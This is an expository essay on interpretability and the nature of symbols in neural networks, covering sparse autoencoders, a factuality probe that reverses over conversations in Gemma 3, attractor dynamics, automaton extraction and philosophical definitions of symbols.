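The method rebuilt the states of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, about as accurately as ordinary sparse autoencoders did. In 50 short stories with clear breaks between events, the predictable parts of two tokens were much more alike when they belonged to the same event. Ordinary autoencoders mostly missed this structure, and they tended to reflect the misleading reading of sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb.

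In the most relevant test, researchers placed familiar words such as "apple" and "car" in an unfamiliar arrangement on a graph and gave the model a list produced by a random walk along the graph's connections. Only this list determined which words counted as neighbours. The predictable part recovered the layout of the graph, whereas ordinary autoencoders recovered it only partly. When the researchers replaced the predictable part of the last state with the one for another word, the model's predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words.

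Temporal Feature Analysis captures information that a state gets from its context. But it describes both this contextual part and the new part of the state with the same fixed dictionary, so it doesn't allow a direction to change its meaning. It still assumes that the new parts of different states are independent, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong.

### Does retraining give the same dictionary?

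If a dictionary lists the model's real units, retraining the autoencoder from a different random start should recover much the same directions. Accurate reconstruction isn't enough to show that the units are real. A dictionary with only (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reconstructs the state (3, 4) perfectly, but it uses two features where the larger dictionary uses one.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained a related tool, the crosscoder, from three random starts. The reconstructions were consistently good, usually adding less than 0.2 to the language model's prediction error. This is evidence that the training is reliable, but the reconstruction score does not measure whether the three dictionaries match.

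Bayazit and colleagues built the crosscoder to follow features as a language model trains. The crosscoder learns one list of features for several stages of training at once and gives each feature its own direction at each stage. Because all the stages process the same text, a feature can keep its identity while its direction changes. Training a separate autoencoder for each stage would produce separate lists of features with no common labels.

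Researchers estimated how much deleting each feature would harm the model's grammar at different stages of training. In Pythia-1B, one feature responded to plural nouns describing people, such as "students". Of its total effect across the stages, 2% occurred after 1 billion tokens of training, 68% after 4 billion and 30% after 286 billion. Other features responded to word fragments such as "-ists" and mattered mainly in the earlier stages. A dictionary of features learned at one stage may therefore describe the same model poorly at a later stage.

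### A factuality direction that reverses

A direction can also become misleading within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model from Google, using yes-or-no questions. Some were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has conscious experiences. The true answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest.

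The researchers added each question to the conversation twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer. This let them study the model's response to both answers, whichever it would have given itself. They then trained a linear probe on the generic questions to separate true answers from false ones. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the true and false answers, then

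margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

with the sum taken over all the questions. Suppose there are two questions. The true answers score 3 and 2, and the false ones −2 and −1, so the margin is 5 + 3 = 8. If the true answers later score −1 and 0, and the false ones 2 and 1, the margin is −3 − 1 = −4. A negative margin means that the false answers now look more "factual" to the probe. Lowering every score by the same amount would leave the margin unchanged.

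In the first experiment, the user declared it "opposite day" and asked for false answers, with two examples following the request. The margin for new generic questions then became negative, and a direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. The probe may have learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt. The prompt reduced the model's accuracy on general facts from 99% to 11.8%, so the new probe's direction had to favour true answers even when the model would give false ones. They used this stricter probe for the conversations that followed.

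The researchers gave Gemma two conversations it had not written, presenting the model's lines as Gemma's own. In one, a published conversation, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin for questions on its topic had become negative, while the margin for generic questions had changed little. Similarly, Gemma's accuracy on general facts was still 95% after either conversation, but its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on consciousness and from 77.8% to zero on chakras. The chakra result is more convincing, because what counts as a true answer about a model's consciousness is debatable.

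The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin went back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Stories had much less effect. After the model apparently wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions on that topic hardly moved. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma, but still much less than in the conversations.

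The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer, showed the same reversal on opposite day. Qwen3 14B answered the consciousness questions at near chance even without a conversation, so the researchers couldn't test it on the rest.

Another experiment steered Gemma along a different direction at the token just before the answer. With no prior conversation, this made Gemma more likely to say "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to say "no", but after the consciousness conversation it still favoured "yes". An intervention that works in one long conversation can therefore have the opposite effect in another.

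### What changed?

The direction may have changed its meaning, so that a high score now marks falsehood. It can't have done so for every subject, because generic facts kept their positive margin. The meaning would have had to reverse for claims about chakras and stay the same for claims about sound in a vacuum, which is possible but would be rather strange. The steering result is the best evidence for such a change, but it concerns a different direction at a different position and appeared in only one of the two conversations.

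The direction may instead have kept its meaning while the model changed what it treated as true. This explains why only the relevant questions reversed and why Gemma's answers changed with them. It fits the scripted argument less well, because the model would have had to change what it treated as true with every speaker. Lampinen and colleagues also ended the chakra conversation with a scripted exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin moved much of the way back but remained negative. A lasting change of belief would probably have been harder to undo.

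The third possibility is that the probe always measured what the current speaker believes rather than factuality. For generic questions, the speaker's beliefs match the truth. On opposite day, the speaker says false things but still knows the truth, so the stricter probe could pass that test too. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, which is probably the simplest reading of their results.

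On this reading, the direction follows a fixed rule while its referent changes, like the mental word for "here" or the "mine" direction in Othello-GPT.

An experiment could separate truth, the speaker's view and the spoken answer by varying them independently. Suppose the model plays a character who is either right or wrong about whether sound travels through a vacuum, and the user asks for either plain answers or opposite ones:

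| Character | Instruction | True answer | Character's view | Spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Plain | No | No | No |
| Right | Opposite | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong | Plain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Opposite | No | Yes | No |

A direction for truth would favour "No" in every row. A direction for the character's view would favour "Yes" in the last two rows, and one for the spoken answer would favour "Yes" in the middle two. The existing experiments resemble the first three rows, but the stricter probe's training included the second row. The last row would be a new test, because the character's view differs from both the truth and the spoken answer.

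This would not show whether the model still represented the true answer. To test that, researchers could train a second probe to identify the true answer across many characters, then try it on a new character and a new topic. If the probe succeeded, the model would still represent the true answer alongside the character's view. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the model might represent the answer in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

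Researchers could test whether the direction itself had changed its meaning by editing the state at the answer and then asking the model whether that answer was correct. Suppose that before the conversation, a push towards "factual" makes the model more likely to accept the answer. If the same push makes it more likely to reject the answer after the conversation, the later layers are using the direction differently.

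## How continuous activity yields discrete states

In a test like this, the edited state can lie anywhere along the direction, but the model either accepts the answer or rejects it, so at some point a continuous quantity becomes one of two alternatives. Anything symbol-like inside the model seems to need a similar step, because researchers must be able to tell whether two occurrences are the same state. The system's own dynamics can produce this division, or an observer can impose it by drawing boundaries on the recorded activity.

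### One unit with two resting states

A single unit that feeds its activity back into itself is enough to show how dynamics can produce discrete states. Write x(t) for its activity at step t and u for any outside input:

x(t + 1) = tanh(2x(t) + u)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With no input, a unit that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, then settles near 0.96. If it starts at −0.1, it settles near −0.96.

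These two values are fixed points because the update leaves them unchanged. Near 0.96, each step shrinks a small disturbance to about 17% of its size, so the unit returns. Zero is also a fixed point, but it is unstable because each step roughly doubles a small disturbance there, and the unit moves away. A stable fixed point is the simplest kind of attractor, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. Here the positive numbers form one basin and the negative numbers the other.

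Suppose the unit rests at −0.96 and receives a pulse of u = 3 for one step. It jumps to about 0.80, then climbs to 0.92, 0.95 and finally 0.96, where it stays after the pulse ends. A pulse of 1 moves it only to −0.72, and it falls back. A pulse of 1.9 moves it to −0.015, just short of the boundary, and it stays near zero for several steps before returning to −0.96.

The unit therefore keeps a record of the pulse despite small disturbances. A researcher could count the two resting states, and recognise each one when it recurred, without knowing where the pulse came from. But the count depends on the input, because a steady input above about 0.53 removes the lower resting state.

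### Fixed and slow points in trained networks

In a network of a thousand units, running a simulation until it settles will find the attractors but miss the unstable points between them. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a search that finds both. Let F(x) be the velocity of the network at state x, meaning how fast and in what direction its state would move from there. They looked for states that minimise

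q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is zero exactly at the fixed points. They began the search from many states that the network passed through in normal operation. Around each point they found, they approximated the dynamics with a linear system to see which disturbances would grow and which would shrink. At a saddle point, some disturbances shrink and others grow.

One of their networks had 1,000 units and three input lines, each of which occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1. Each of the three outputs had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its line. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three signs, though nobody had designed the network to have them. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the last two had no obvious use. As the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse, the network's path passed closer to a saddle and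 then crossed to the neighbouring attractor, much as the single unit does with a pulse near 1.9.

Another of their networks, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, which could take any value. It stored the two values on a surface of slow points, where q is tiny but mostly not zero. The state drifted along this surface over 1,000 simulated seconds, but a normal trial lasted only about 30 seconds, so the drift hardly mattered.

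Researchers later found the one-dimensional version, a line attractor, in networks trained to judge the sentiment of reviews (*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, 2019). The state can stop almost anywhere along the line, so its position can serve as a running total. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) confirmed that a disturbance along such a line neither grows nor shrinks much.

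An attractor therefore does not have to be a discrete state. Researchers can tell the difference by nudging the activity, since a small nudge to the bistable unit disappears, while a nudge along a line attractor lasts. The theorem behind the linear approximation doesn't cover points where some disturbance neither grows nor shrinks, such as those on an ideal line attractor. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) reports that this theoretical gap has caused no major trouble in practice.

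### Recent work and its exceptions

These results are old and come from small networks, but the basic finding has held up. The review *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. According to *KPFlow* (2025), several studies of the three-bit task have found attractors at the corners of a cube. Researchers could therefore match states across networks by their place in this arrangement, without matching individual units.

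Some of this agreement comes from how people train networks. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 networks to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. All 40 developed two line attractors, one for each cue. Qian and Pehlevan then trained more networks with a penalty on activity that linearly predicted an earlier network's activity. These networks solved the task with oscillations and distinguished the two cues by the shape of the path their activity took. The standard networks had distinguished them by the path's location.

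On the three-bit task, the penalised networks held discrete memories without fixed-point attractors, so a search for fixed points would have missed those memories. The result is also relevant to brains because, as Qian and Pehlevan point out, neural activity often keeps changing while an animal holds something in memory.

Attractors can also move. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studied the Continuous Thought Machine, a network that classifies an image over a series of internal steps. At each step the state moves towards a fixed point, but the network's memory then changes and shifts that point. The state ends up almost exactly where the fixed point was one step earlier. Untrained versions of the network also had attracting fixed points, so the attraction comes from the architecture and is not evidence of what the network has learned.

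Transformers are harder to describe this way because each layer has its own weights, so the state doesn't pass repeatedly through one update rule. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) found that GPT-2-medium's activity fluctuates differently during reasoning than during repetition, but their measure does not locate attractors.

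### Categories without a resting state

An agent can also sort things into categories without settling into a different internal state for each. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses a simulated agent that evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent had seven distance sensors, five internal neurons and two motor neurons, and could move only sideways. It scored 97% on 10,000 random trials. It first centred itself under the object, then scanned back and forth, and then either stayed underneath or moved away.

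Beer also tested shapes between a circle and a diamond. The agent mostly caught those up to about 30% of the way to a diamond and avoided the rest, except for a band of errors around 85%. It relied mainly on width. To find out when the agent decided, Beer swapped one shape for the other at different moments during the fall. The agent could be committed to catching at one moment and uncommitted shortly afterwards. Beer describes the decision as "repeatedly made and unmade", and it became stable only when the movement was nearly complete.

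Since the object never stops falling, the combined system of agent and object has no fixed points. If someone held the object still, the agent's velocity would settle at some value. In a normal trial, that value keeps changing as the object falls, and the velocity lags behind it. The state in the Continuous Thought Machine trails a moving fixed point in a similar way.

Beer found no circle or corner detectors in the agent, and no evidence that any combination of its internal neurons represented width. The weakest criterion for representation requires only that the neurons carry information about width. They must meet it at some point, because width can affect the agent's movements only through them. Beer objects that calling such activity a representation adds nothing to the dynamical explanation. This is easier to argue for a task in which the object is always in view, a criticism Beer accepts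 as partly true.

In *Dynamics Underneath Symbols*, Nakajima (2014) studied agents that seem to understand a symbol. Each agent walks up the stem of a T-shaped maze and sees only its own cell and the eight around it. On the way it passes a token, a small pattern of occupied cells that means either "go left" or "go right". Nakajima compared the best agent after 100 generations of evolution with the best after 1,500.

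The earlier agent's response to the left token depended on where the token was. The agent went left when the token was at positions 15 to 24, counting down from the junction. At 14 other positions it went right, and at six it reached neither arm. The agent's activity was already cycling on its own, so the token's effect depended on when the agent met it.

The later agent chose correctly at every position, but its response depended on the maze as well as its network. Without a token it went right, and after a left token it used the right-hand wall to change direction, so the same token might well have had another effect in a maze without that wall.

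Nakajima then placed both tokens in the maze. When they were within about eight cells of each other, the earlier agent went left whichever token came first. The later agent nearly always followed the first token it met. Nakajima concludes that a token's meaning for such agents is a process that takes time and spans both agent and environment. But Nakajima also allows that the later agent may have a static representation, which seems fair because evolution had by then made the response to a token much less dependent on context.

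### Turning a path into a sequence of symbols

Symbolic dynamics converts a continuous path into a string of labels. The researcher divides the state space into non-overlapping cells, which together form a partition, and records which cell the system is in at each step. According to *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (2026), Morse and Hedlund established the theory in 1938.

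One example is a system whose state is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Each step doubles the number and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more (x → 2x mod 1). The table shows the paths from two starting points, labeled using two partitions. The first partition cuts the range at one half and labels the lower part 0 and the upper part 1. The second labels the middle half, from 0.25 to 0.75, as M and the rest as O.

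| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First path | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cut at one half | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle half against the rest | M | M | O | M | O | M |
| Second path | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cut at one half | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle half against the rest | M | M | O | M | O | M |

The labels from the cut at one half are the binary digits of the starting point, so a start at 0.3 gives a sequence beginning 010011. Each label halves the range of possible starting points, so after ten labels the researcher knows the start to within about a thousandth. Any two different starting points eventually get different labels.

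With the middle-half partition, the paths from 0.3 and 0.7 get the same label at every step, so the labels can't be used to distinguish them, however long the recording. Both points are the same distance from one half, on opposite sides, and the doubling rule preserves this symmetry. At each step, the two paths are therefore either both inside the middle half or both outside it.

A partition is generating if long enough sequences of labels narrow the possible states down to a single point. In the definition given in *Symbolic Dynamics and Markov Partitions*, the size of the largest set of states that share a sequence of labels must shrink to zero as the sequence gets longer. For the doubling rule, the partition that cuts at one half is generating, but the middle-half partition is not.

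One way to look for a generating partition is to measure how much new information each label adds. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (2022) explains that generating partitions achieve the maximum. A partition that falls below the maximum can therefore be ruled out, but reaching it doesn't prove that a partition is generating. For random starting points, the cut at one half gives 1 bit per step, the most this system can produce. The middle-half partition is not generating, yet it also gives 1 bit per step, because its label records whether the next two binary digits differ, which is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

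For experimental recordings, researchers often just pick a threshold and note when the signal crosses it. *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series* warns that a misplaced threshold may misrepresent the underlying dynamics. Finding the right place in a complicated system is still difficult, according to the 2026 work on ordinal patterns.

### Extracting a machine from a network

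A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states, a rule for which state follows each input, and an output for each state. For example, a machine that tracks whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s needs two states. A 1 switches it to the other state, and a 0 leaves the state unchanged. When a recurrent network performs this task correctly, its continuous activity might implement the same two-state machine.

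In the early 1990s, researchers including Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, began extracting automata from networks. The usual method was to divide the network's state space into cells, treat each cell as a state of the automaton, and record which cell followed which after each input.

Regular grids become unmanageable as networks grow. Splitting each unit's range in two gives 256 cells for a network with eight units and more than 10³⁰ for one with 100. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) instead uses the network as a teacher for a learning algorithm, which proposes an automaton, finds inputs on which the automaton and the network disagree, and revises its proposal. But *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) points out that every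 extraction method still has to partition the state space, directly or indirectly.

Other researchers changed the networks. Das and Mozer built one that clustered its own states as it learned. They assumed that the true state belonged to a finite set and that noise had blurred it. This makes extraction easier, but it means that the designers built in the discrete states.

In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe some networks that hold an automaton's states as regions of their state space, and others that learn to predict languages that no finite automaton can recognize. A finite automaton extracted from a network of the second kind could only approximate it.

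### The observer's choice

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that extraction can produce machines that aren't in the network. One reason is that in a chaotic system, tiny differences between states grow quickly. Kolen used a three-unit network that output A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. A thousand states within 0.01 of one point all gave the same output at first. By the seventh step some gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the full range of the network's activity.

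If we divide the range of the doubling rule into three equal cells, A, B and C, then A can be followed by A or B, B by C or A, and C by B or C. An extraction method would return a machine with random transitions, even though the rule is deterministic. Smaller cells only delay the problem, because nearby states in the same cell eventually separate.

In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, Kolen and Pollack (1993) made a more general objection. They imagined a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the dot is in the right half and l if it is in the left. Because the dot spends equal time in each half, every run of r's is followed by a run of l's of the same length, give or take one.

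Wheels turning at different speeds produce runs of different lengths. A finite automaton can't check that two runs of arbitrary length match, because it can't count without limit. The whole collection of sequences therefore needs a context-free grammar, a more powerful kind of rule system. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce three matching runs, and the collection needs a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful still. Kolen and Pollack conclude that a physical system's computational complexity isn't intrinsic, since it depends on how someone observes the system.

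Some of the complexity comes from pooling many wheels, because with two regions, one wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of sequence. Kolen and Pollack anticipated this and got similar results from a single system whose speed varied chaotically. Their example is convincing evidence that a partition can add structure to a description. However, nothing happens to the wheel when the dot crosses the observer's line, whereas the bistable unit goes to a different resting state when it crosses zero. The boundary at zero is therefore part of the unit's own dynamics, unlike the line on the wheel.

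### Boundaries set by the dynamics

A generating partition is one answer to the objection, since whether a partition is generating depends on the dynamics, not on the observer's preferences. But a system can have more than one generating partition. For the doubling rule, cutting the range into quarters also produces one. A generating partition also preserves every difference between states, including those irrelevant to the system's purpose.

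A partition into basins keeps only the distinction that lasts. If we cut the bistable unit at zero, starting points of 0.2 and 0.9 have the same label forever, so the partition isn't generating. If we cut at 0.5 instead and call the two cells low and high, a unit that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.38 and then 0.64, whereas a unit that starts at −0.2 stays low. The extracted machine would then contain a change from low to high that no input caused, which is a sign that the cut is in the wrong place.

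Basins work well for the network with eight attractors. They are less useful for a line attractor, which has no separate basins along its length, or for the networks that hold discrete memories in moving patterns of activity.

Another approach is to group states by their consequences, regardless of location. In automata theory, as Kolen emphasises, two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Distant points in state space can therefore be the same state, while neighbouring points can be different states. The causal states of computational mechanics rest on a similar idea.

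van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed such states as they formed. They trained a recurrent network of 100 units to report whether a sequence contained an even or odd number of 1s, using every sequence up to length 10. Trained networks could also solve the task for sequences of 10,000 digits. To extract an automaton, they treated the activity after each sequence as a state and combined two states only when the activity was the same. This avoids drawing a grid in advance, although real activations seldom match to the last decimal place, so any such method needs some tolerance.

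Early in training, the automaton grew into a branching tree with separate states for different sequences. This tree fitted the training examples but not longer sequences. States then began to merge, and once enough had merged to make the automaton finite, the network suddenly worked for sequences of every length.

The researchers explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two sequences require the same future outputs, and the network already handles the first correctly. Moving the activity for the second closer to the activity for the first will then improve the output, because similar activity produces similar outputs. Their theory predicts that states merge only if they agree on all future outputs, and all 103,460 pairs that merged did agree. Some states that agreed stayed separate, mostly those for short sequences, so the network's automaton can be larger than necessary.

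Here the boundaries between states came from the network's own training, which is a good reply to the claim that an observer always draws them. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) reported earlier evidence for this in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*. They found that extraction worked better if a network kept training after it had learned its task perfectly, because the extra training compressed its state space. But both studies used tasks that a finite automaton can solve, and training on ordinary language may never put much pressure on a network to merge its states so completely.

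How states group by their consequences also depends on what the predictor knows. Under the doubling rule, with the interval cut at one half, no two starting points have the same future labels, so someone who knows the exact starting point needs infinitely many states. Someone who sees only the past labels needs one, because the labels are the binary digits of a random number, which are as unpredictable as coin tosses.

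## Definitions of a symbol

If a system's own dynamics keep two states apart, an observer can tell when either one recurs. Theorists disagree about what else a state needs to count as a symbol. The bistable unit is a good test case because it is simple. It rests near 0.96 or −0.96 until a strong enough pulse switches it to the other value. To give it something to refer to, suppose a light sensor sends it a positive pulse whenever a lamp flashes, and a motor runs while the unit is in its upper state.

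### Physical symbol systems

Newell and Simon define a symbol as a physical pattern that can be part of an expression. They say an expression designates whatever object it gives the system access to. Some expressions designate processes, and the system interprets such an expression by carrying out the process.

The definition has five further requirements. Any symbol must be able to designate any expression. Each process the machine can perform must have an expression that designates it. The machine must be able to create any expression and change it in any way. Expressions must last until the machine modifies or deletes them, and the number it can hold must be essentially unlimited. General-purpose computers come close to meeting all five, as Newell and Simon intended, while the bistable unit has no expressions.

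A computer's memory shows how designation works. Suppose memory cell 6 holds the number 17, and a process receives the pattern 0110, which is 6 in binary. The process adds one to the number in that cell and gives 18. If someone changes the number in the cell to 20, the same pattern leads to 21, so the result depends on what the cell holds. Designation therefore needs a referent, but the referent can be inside the machine, as it is here, rather than in the outside world.

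Newell returned to the idea in *Physical symbol systems* (1980). In his definition, as quoted in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (Augusto, 2021), X designates Y relative to a process P if P's behaviour depends on Y when P takes X as input. The process matters because another part of the computer might use 0110 as a plain number and never read cell 6. Newell also explained how a system can designate something it is no longer in contact with. If it creates an expression that depends on an object, a later process that follows the expression will also depend on the object.

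By this standard, the bistable unit's upper state designates the lamp's flash relative to the motor. The dependence is weaker than in the memory example, where changing the number in the cell immediately changes the result. Changing the lamp after it has flashed does not affect the motor.

Errors are harder to fit into Newell's formula. If an electrical fault pushes the unit into its upper state, the motor runs without a flash. The motor's behaviour then depends on the fault, and the formula gives no reason to say that the state still designates a flash but does so incorrectly. Goel (1991), in *Notationality and the Information Processing Mind*, notes the related difficulty that reference in computers depends on causes, while people can also refer to fictional things that never caused anything.

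### The complaint that anything counts

In *Symbol Systems*, Anderson and Perlis (2002) say it would be difficult to name a physical thing that the 1976 definition excludes. They explain that in 1980 Newell defined a symbol by the system it belongs to. A physical symbol system is a universal machine, which people can program to carry out any possible computation, and a symbol is whatever designates something in such a machine, so almost anything can be a symbol.

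This complaint is only partly fair. A pebble could serve as a symbol in a suitable machine, but a strict reading of the definition excludes nearly everything, including almost all pebbles, because it requires a symbol to belong to a universal machine.

The complaint applies better to Simon's later use of "symbol". In 1993, he and Vera described symbols as patterns that a system can judge to be the same or different and use to designate things. They then claimed that some simple agents used symbols, though critics had offered those agents as examples of intelligence without symbols.

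Anderson and Perlis accept that Pengi, a program that keeps track of things by their current role, such as "the bee that is chasing me", uses symbols, but not that Genghis, one of Brooks's robots, does. Genghis has six legs and stores two numbers for the position of each. One controller adds up the six horizontal positions and sends the total to every leg, so if one leg moves forward, they all shift back slightly. Anderson and Perlis see only a causal link between the numbers and the legs, and add that such states can't combine to form larger structures. The second reason is stronger, because the numbers do designate the legs by Newell's formula.

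Vera and Simon also counted ALVINN, a neural network that steered a vehicle, as a symbol system. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) objected in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems* that this stretched the physical symbol system hypothesis too far. If every internal state that affects behaviour is a symbol, we learn very little about how a network works by finding symbols in it.

### Goodman's conditions

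The philosopher Nelson Goodman approached symbols through notations, such as musical scores, in *Languages of Art* (1968). Goel sets out Goodman's five conditions for a notation, which concern marks, characters and compliance classes. A character is a set of marks that count as the same, such as all the written a's, and its compliance class is the set of things it refers to.

Two conditions concern only the marks. Syntactic disjointness means that no mark belongs to more than one character. Syntactic finite differentiation means that, for any two characters and any mark that doesn't belong to both, someone could in theory rule out at least one of the two. Suppose that marks up to an inch long are one character and longer marks are another. This scheme is disjoint because no mark belongs to both characters, but it isn't finitely differentiated, because every measurement has some error and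 nobody could classify a mark that was close enough to an inch.

The other three conditions concern what the characters refer to:

- Unambiguity: a mark has the same compliance class every time, whatever the context.
- Semantic disjointness: no two characters refer to any of the same things. A notation could not include both "doctor" and "Englishman", because some people are both.
- Semantic finite differentiation: for any two characters with different compliance classes, and any object that doesn't comply with both, someone could in theory determine one with which it doesn't comply. If "a" refers to everything that weighs up to a pound and "b" to everything heavier, the system fails for the same reason as the one-inch marks.

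A set of marks is a notational scheme if it meets the two syntactic conditions, and a notational system if it meets all five conditions. A researcher could therefore show that a network's states form a notational scheme before knowing what any of them refers to.

Goel adapts these conditions to physical machines. Characters must differ in ways that have effects in the machine, such as voltage, and the mechanism that reads them must be able to tell them apart. In each computational step, one physical state must cause the next. All the conditions must keep holding as the machine runs. Goel drops semantic disjointness, since nobody needs to work backwards from a referent to its symbol.

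The voltages in a digital computer vary continuously. Engineers choose two ranges, make sure every voltage within a range has the same effect, and leave a gap between the ranges that has no role in the machine's digital operation. We can treat the bistable unit the same way, with −1 to −0.9 as one character and 0.9 to 1 as the other. A single cut at zero would bring back the problem of the one-inch marks.

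The unit meets these conditions for a notational scheme only if anything that reads it waits for it to settle, and every pulse is either clearly too weak to switch it or clearly strong enough. After a pulse of 1.9, the unit lands just below zero and takes eight more steps to get back below −0.9. If a pulse is neither clearly too weak nor clearly strong enough, states in the same range can have different effects. A pulse of −1.9 would send the unit to its lower state if it started at 0.90, but back to its upper state if it started at 0.99.

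### Does everything compute?

Goel uses the conditions to answer an old objection, raised by John Searle among others. The objection is that a computer's states have content only because people interpret them, and people could also interpret the planets as solving differential equations, or a tree as recording that it is a year older. If everything processes information in this sense, saying that the mind does tells us nothing about the mind.

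Goel replies that most physical systems fail the conditions. In Newtonian physics, a planet's position varies continuously, so its states don't fall into classes that anyone could always tell apart. A colleague suggested dividing the orbit into four quarters and treating each as a state, since the quarters follow one another in a lawlike way. Goel accepts that this is coherent but says that nothing in the physics supports it. The quarters reveal no new regularity, and a planet's exact position within a quarter may affect how it interacts with other bodies. The observer supplies the quarters, like an imagined line on a spinning wheel. In a computer, by contrast, the two voltage ranges help explain how the machine works.

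This is a good answer to the claim that everything computes, but an observer still has to choose which phenomenon to explain, and Goel accepts that one system could qualify under several descriptions. The conditions are also easy to meet on a small scale. An ordinary light switch, with two positions and a gap between them, probably forms a notational scheme.

Goel holds only that the conditions are necessary. An inner language like Fodor's needs a discrete alphabet, so it has to satisfy the syntactic conditions, but a system could satisfy them without combining anything into sentences. In 1991, Goel suggested that connectionists trying to interpret hidden units were in effect looking for a description under which the network was notational. The same might be true of some later work with probes and dictionaries of features. However, a direction that measures a concept by degrees would fail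 the conditions, because some positions along it would always be too close together to tell apart.

Goel also relaxes Goodman's unambiguity condition, requiring a symbol to have a single compliance class only at each moment. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had argued that the meaning of symbols in computers often depends on context. For example, one function in a program may use the variable DeviceJ for a printer while another uses it for a plotter. Goel replies that the machine has access to only one of these meanings at a time. By this standard, the "mine" direction in Othello-GPT can stand for black discs on one turn and white discs on the next without being ambiguous.

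Still, Goel thinks this defence of computation has a serious drawback. The conditions guarantee that someone could assign content to the machine's states and recover it later, but the machine would behave the same way if nobody did. Goel believes human thoughts are different because a thought has a definite content whether or not anyone interprets it, and that content helps to cause behaviour. Goel considers this difference obvious and doesn't argue for it, though Dennett rejects it.

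Another worry is that people mostly use symbol systems that aren't notational, such as natural languages, pictures and diagrams. It would be odd if they could do so only by translating everything into an inner notation. Goel's conditions also require every intermediate step of a computation to be interpretable, but we have no evidence that the processes between one thought and the next are about anything. Goel concludes that talk of information processing is empty without these conditions but may no longer be about human cognition if we impose them.

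### Rules, combinations and grounding

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave a stricter, eight-part definition of a symbol system. The system has (1) arbitrary physical tokens, which it manipulates by (2) explicit rules that (3) themselves consist of tokens. The manipulation (4) depends only on the tokens' shapes and (5) consists of combining and recombining tokens according to the rules. The system contains (6) basic tokens and (7) strings made from them, and (8) all of it, including the rules, has a systematic interpretation.

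Harnad gives a thermostat as an example of something that does not meet the definition. It turns the heating on below 70 degrees, so it behaves in accordance with a rule, but it does not contain the rule written out in tokens. Harnad also held that an isolated part can't be symbolic, because the definition applies to the whole system. The bistable unit fails the definition for both reasons. Harnad agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that neural networks did not meet it either, because their patterns did not combine and recombine in a way that anyone could interpret systematically.

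Only the last part of the definition concerns meaning, and it requires only that the symbols can be interpreted, not that they have an actual referent. For example, the same sum on a pocket calculator can be about apples or kilometres. Harnad saw this as a serious weakness in any theory that treats the mind as a symbol system, because the meaning has to come from the people who use the system. He called this the symbol grounding problem.

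Harnad compared the symbol grounding problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters the learner doesn't understand. A cryptographer might eventually succeed by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world, but someone with no first language would have no way to begin.

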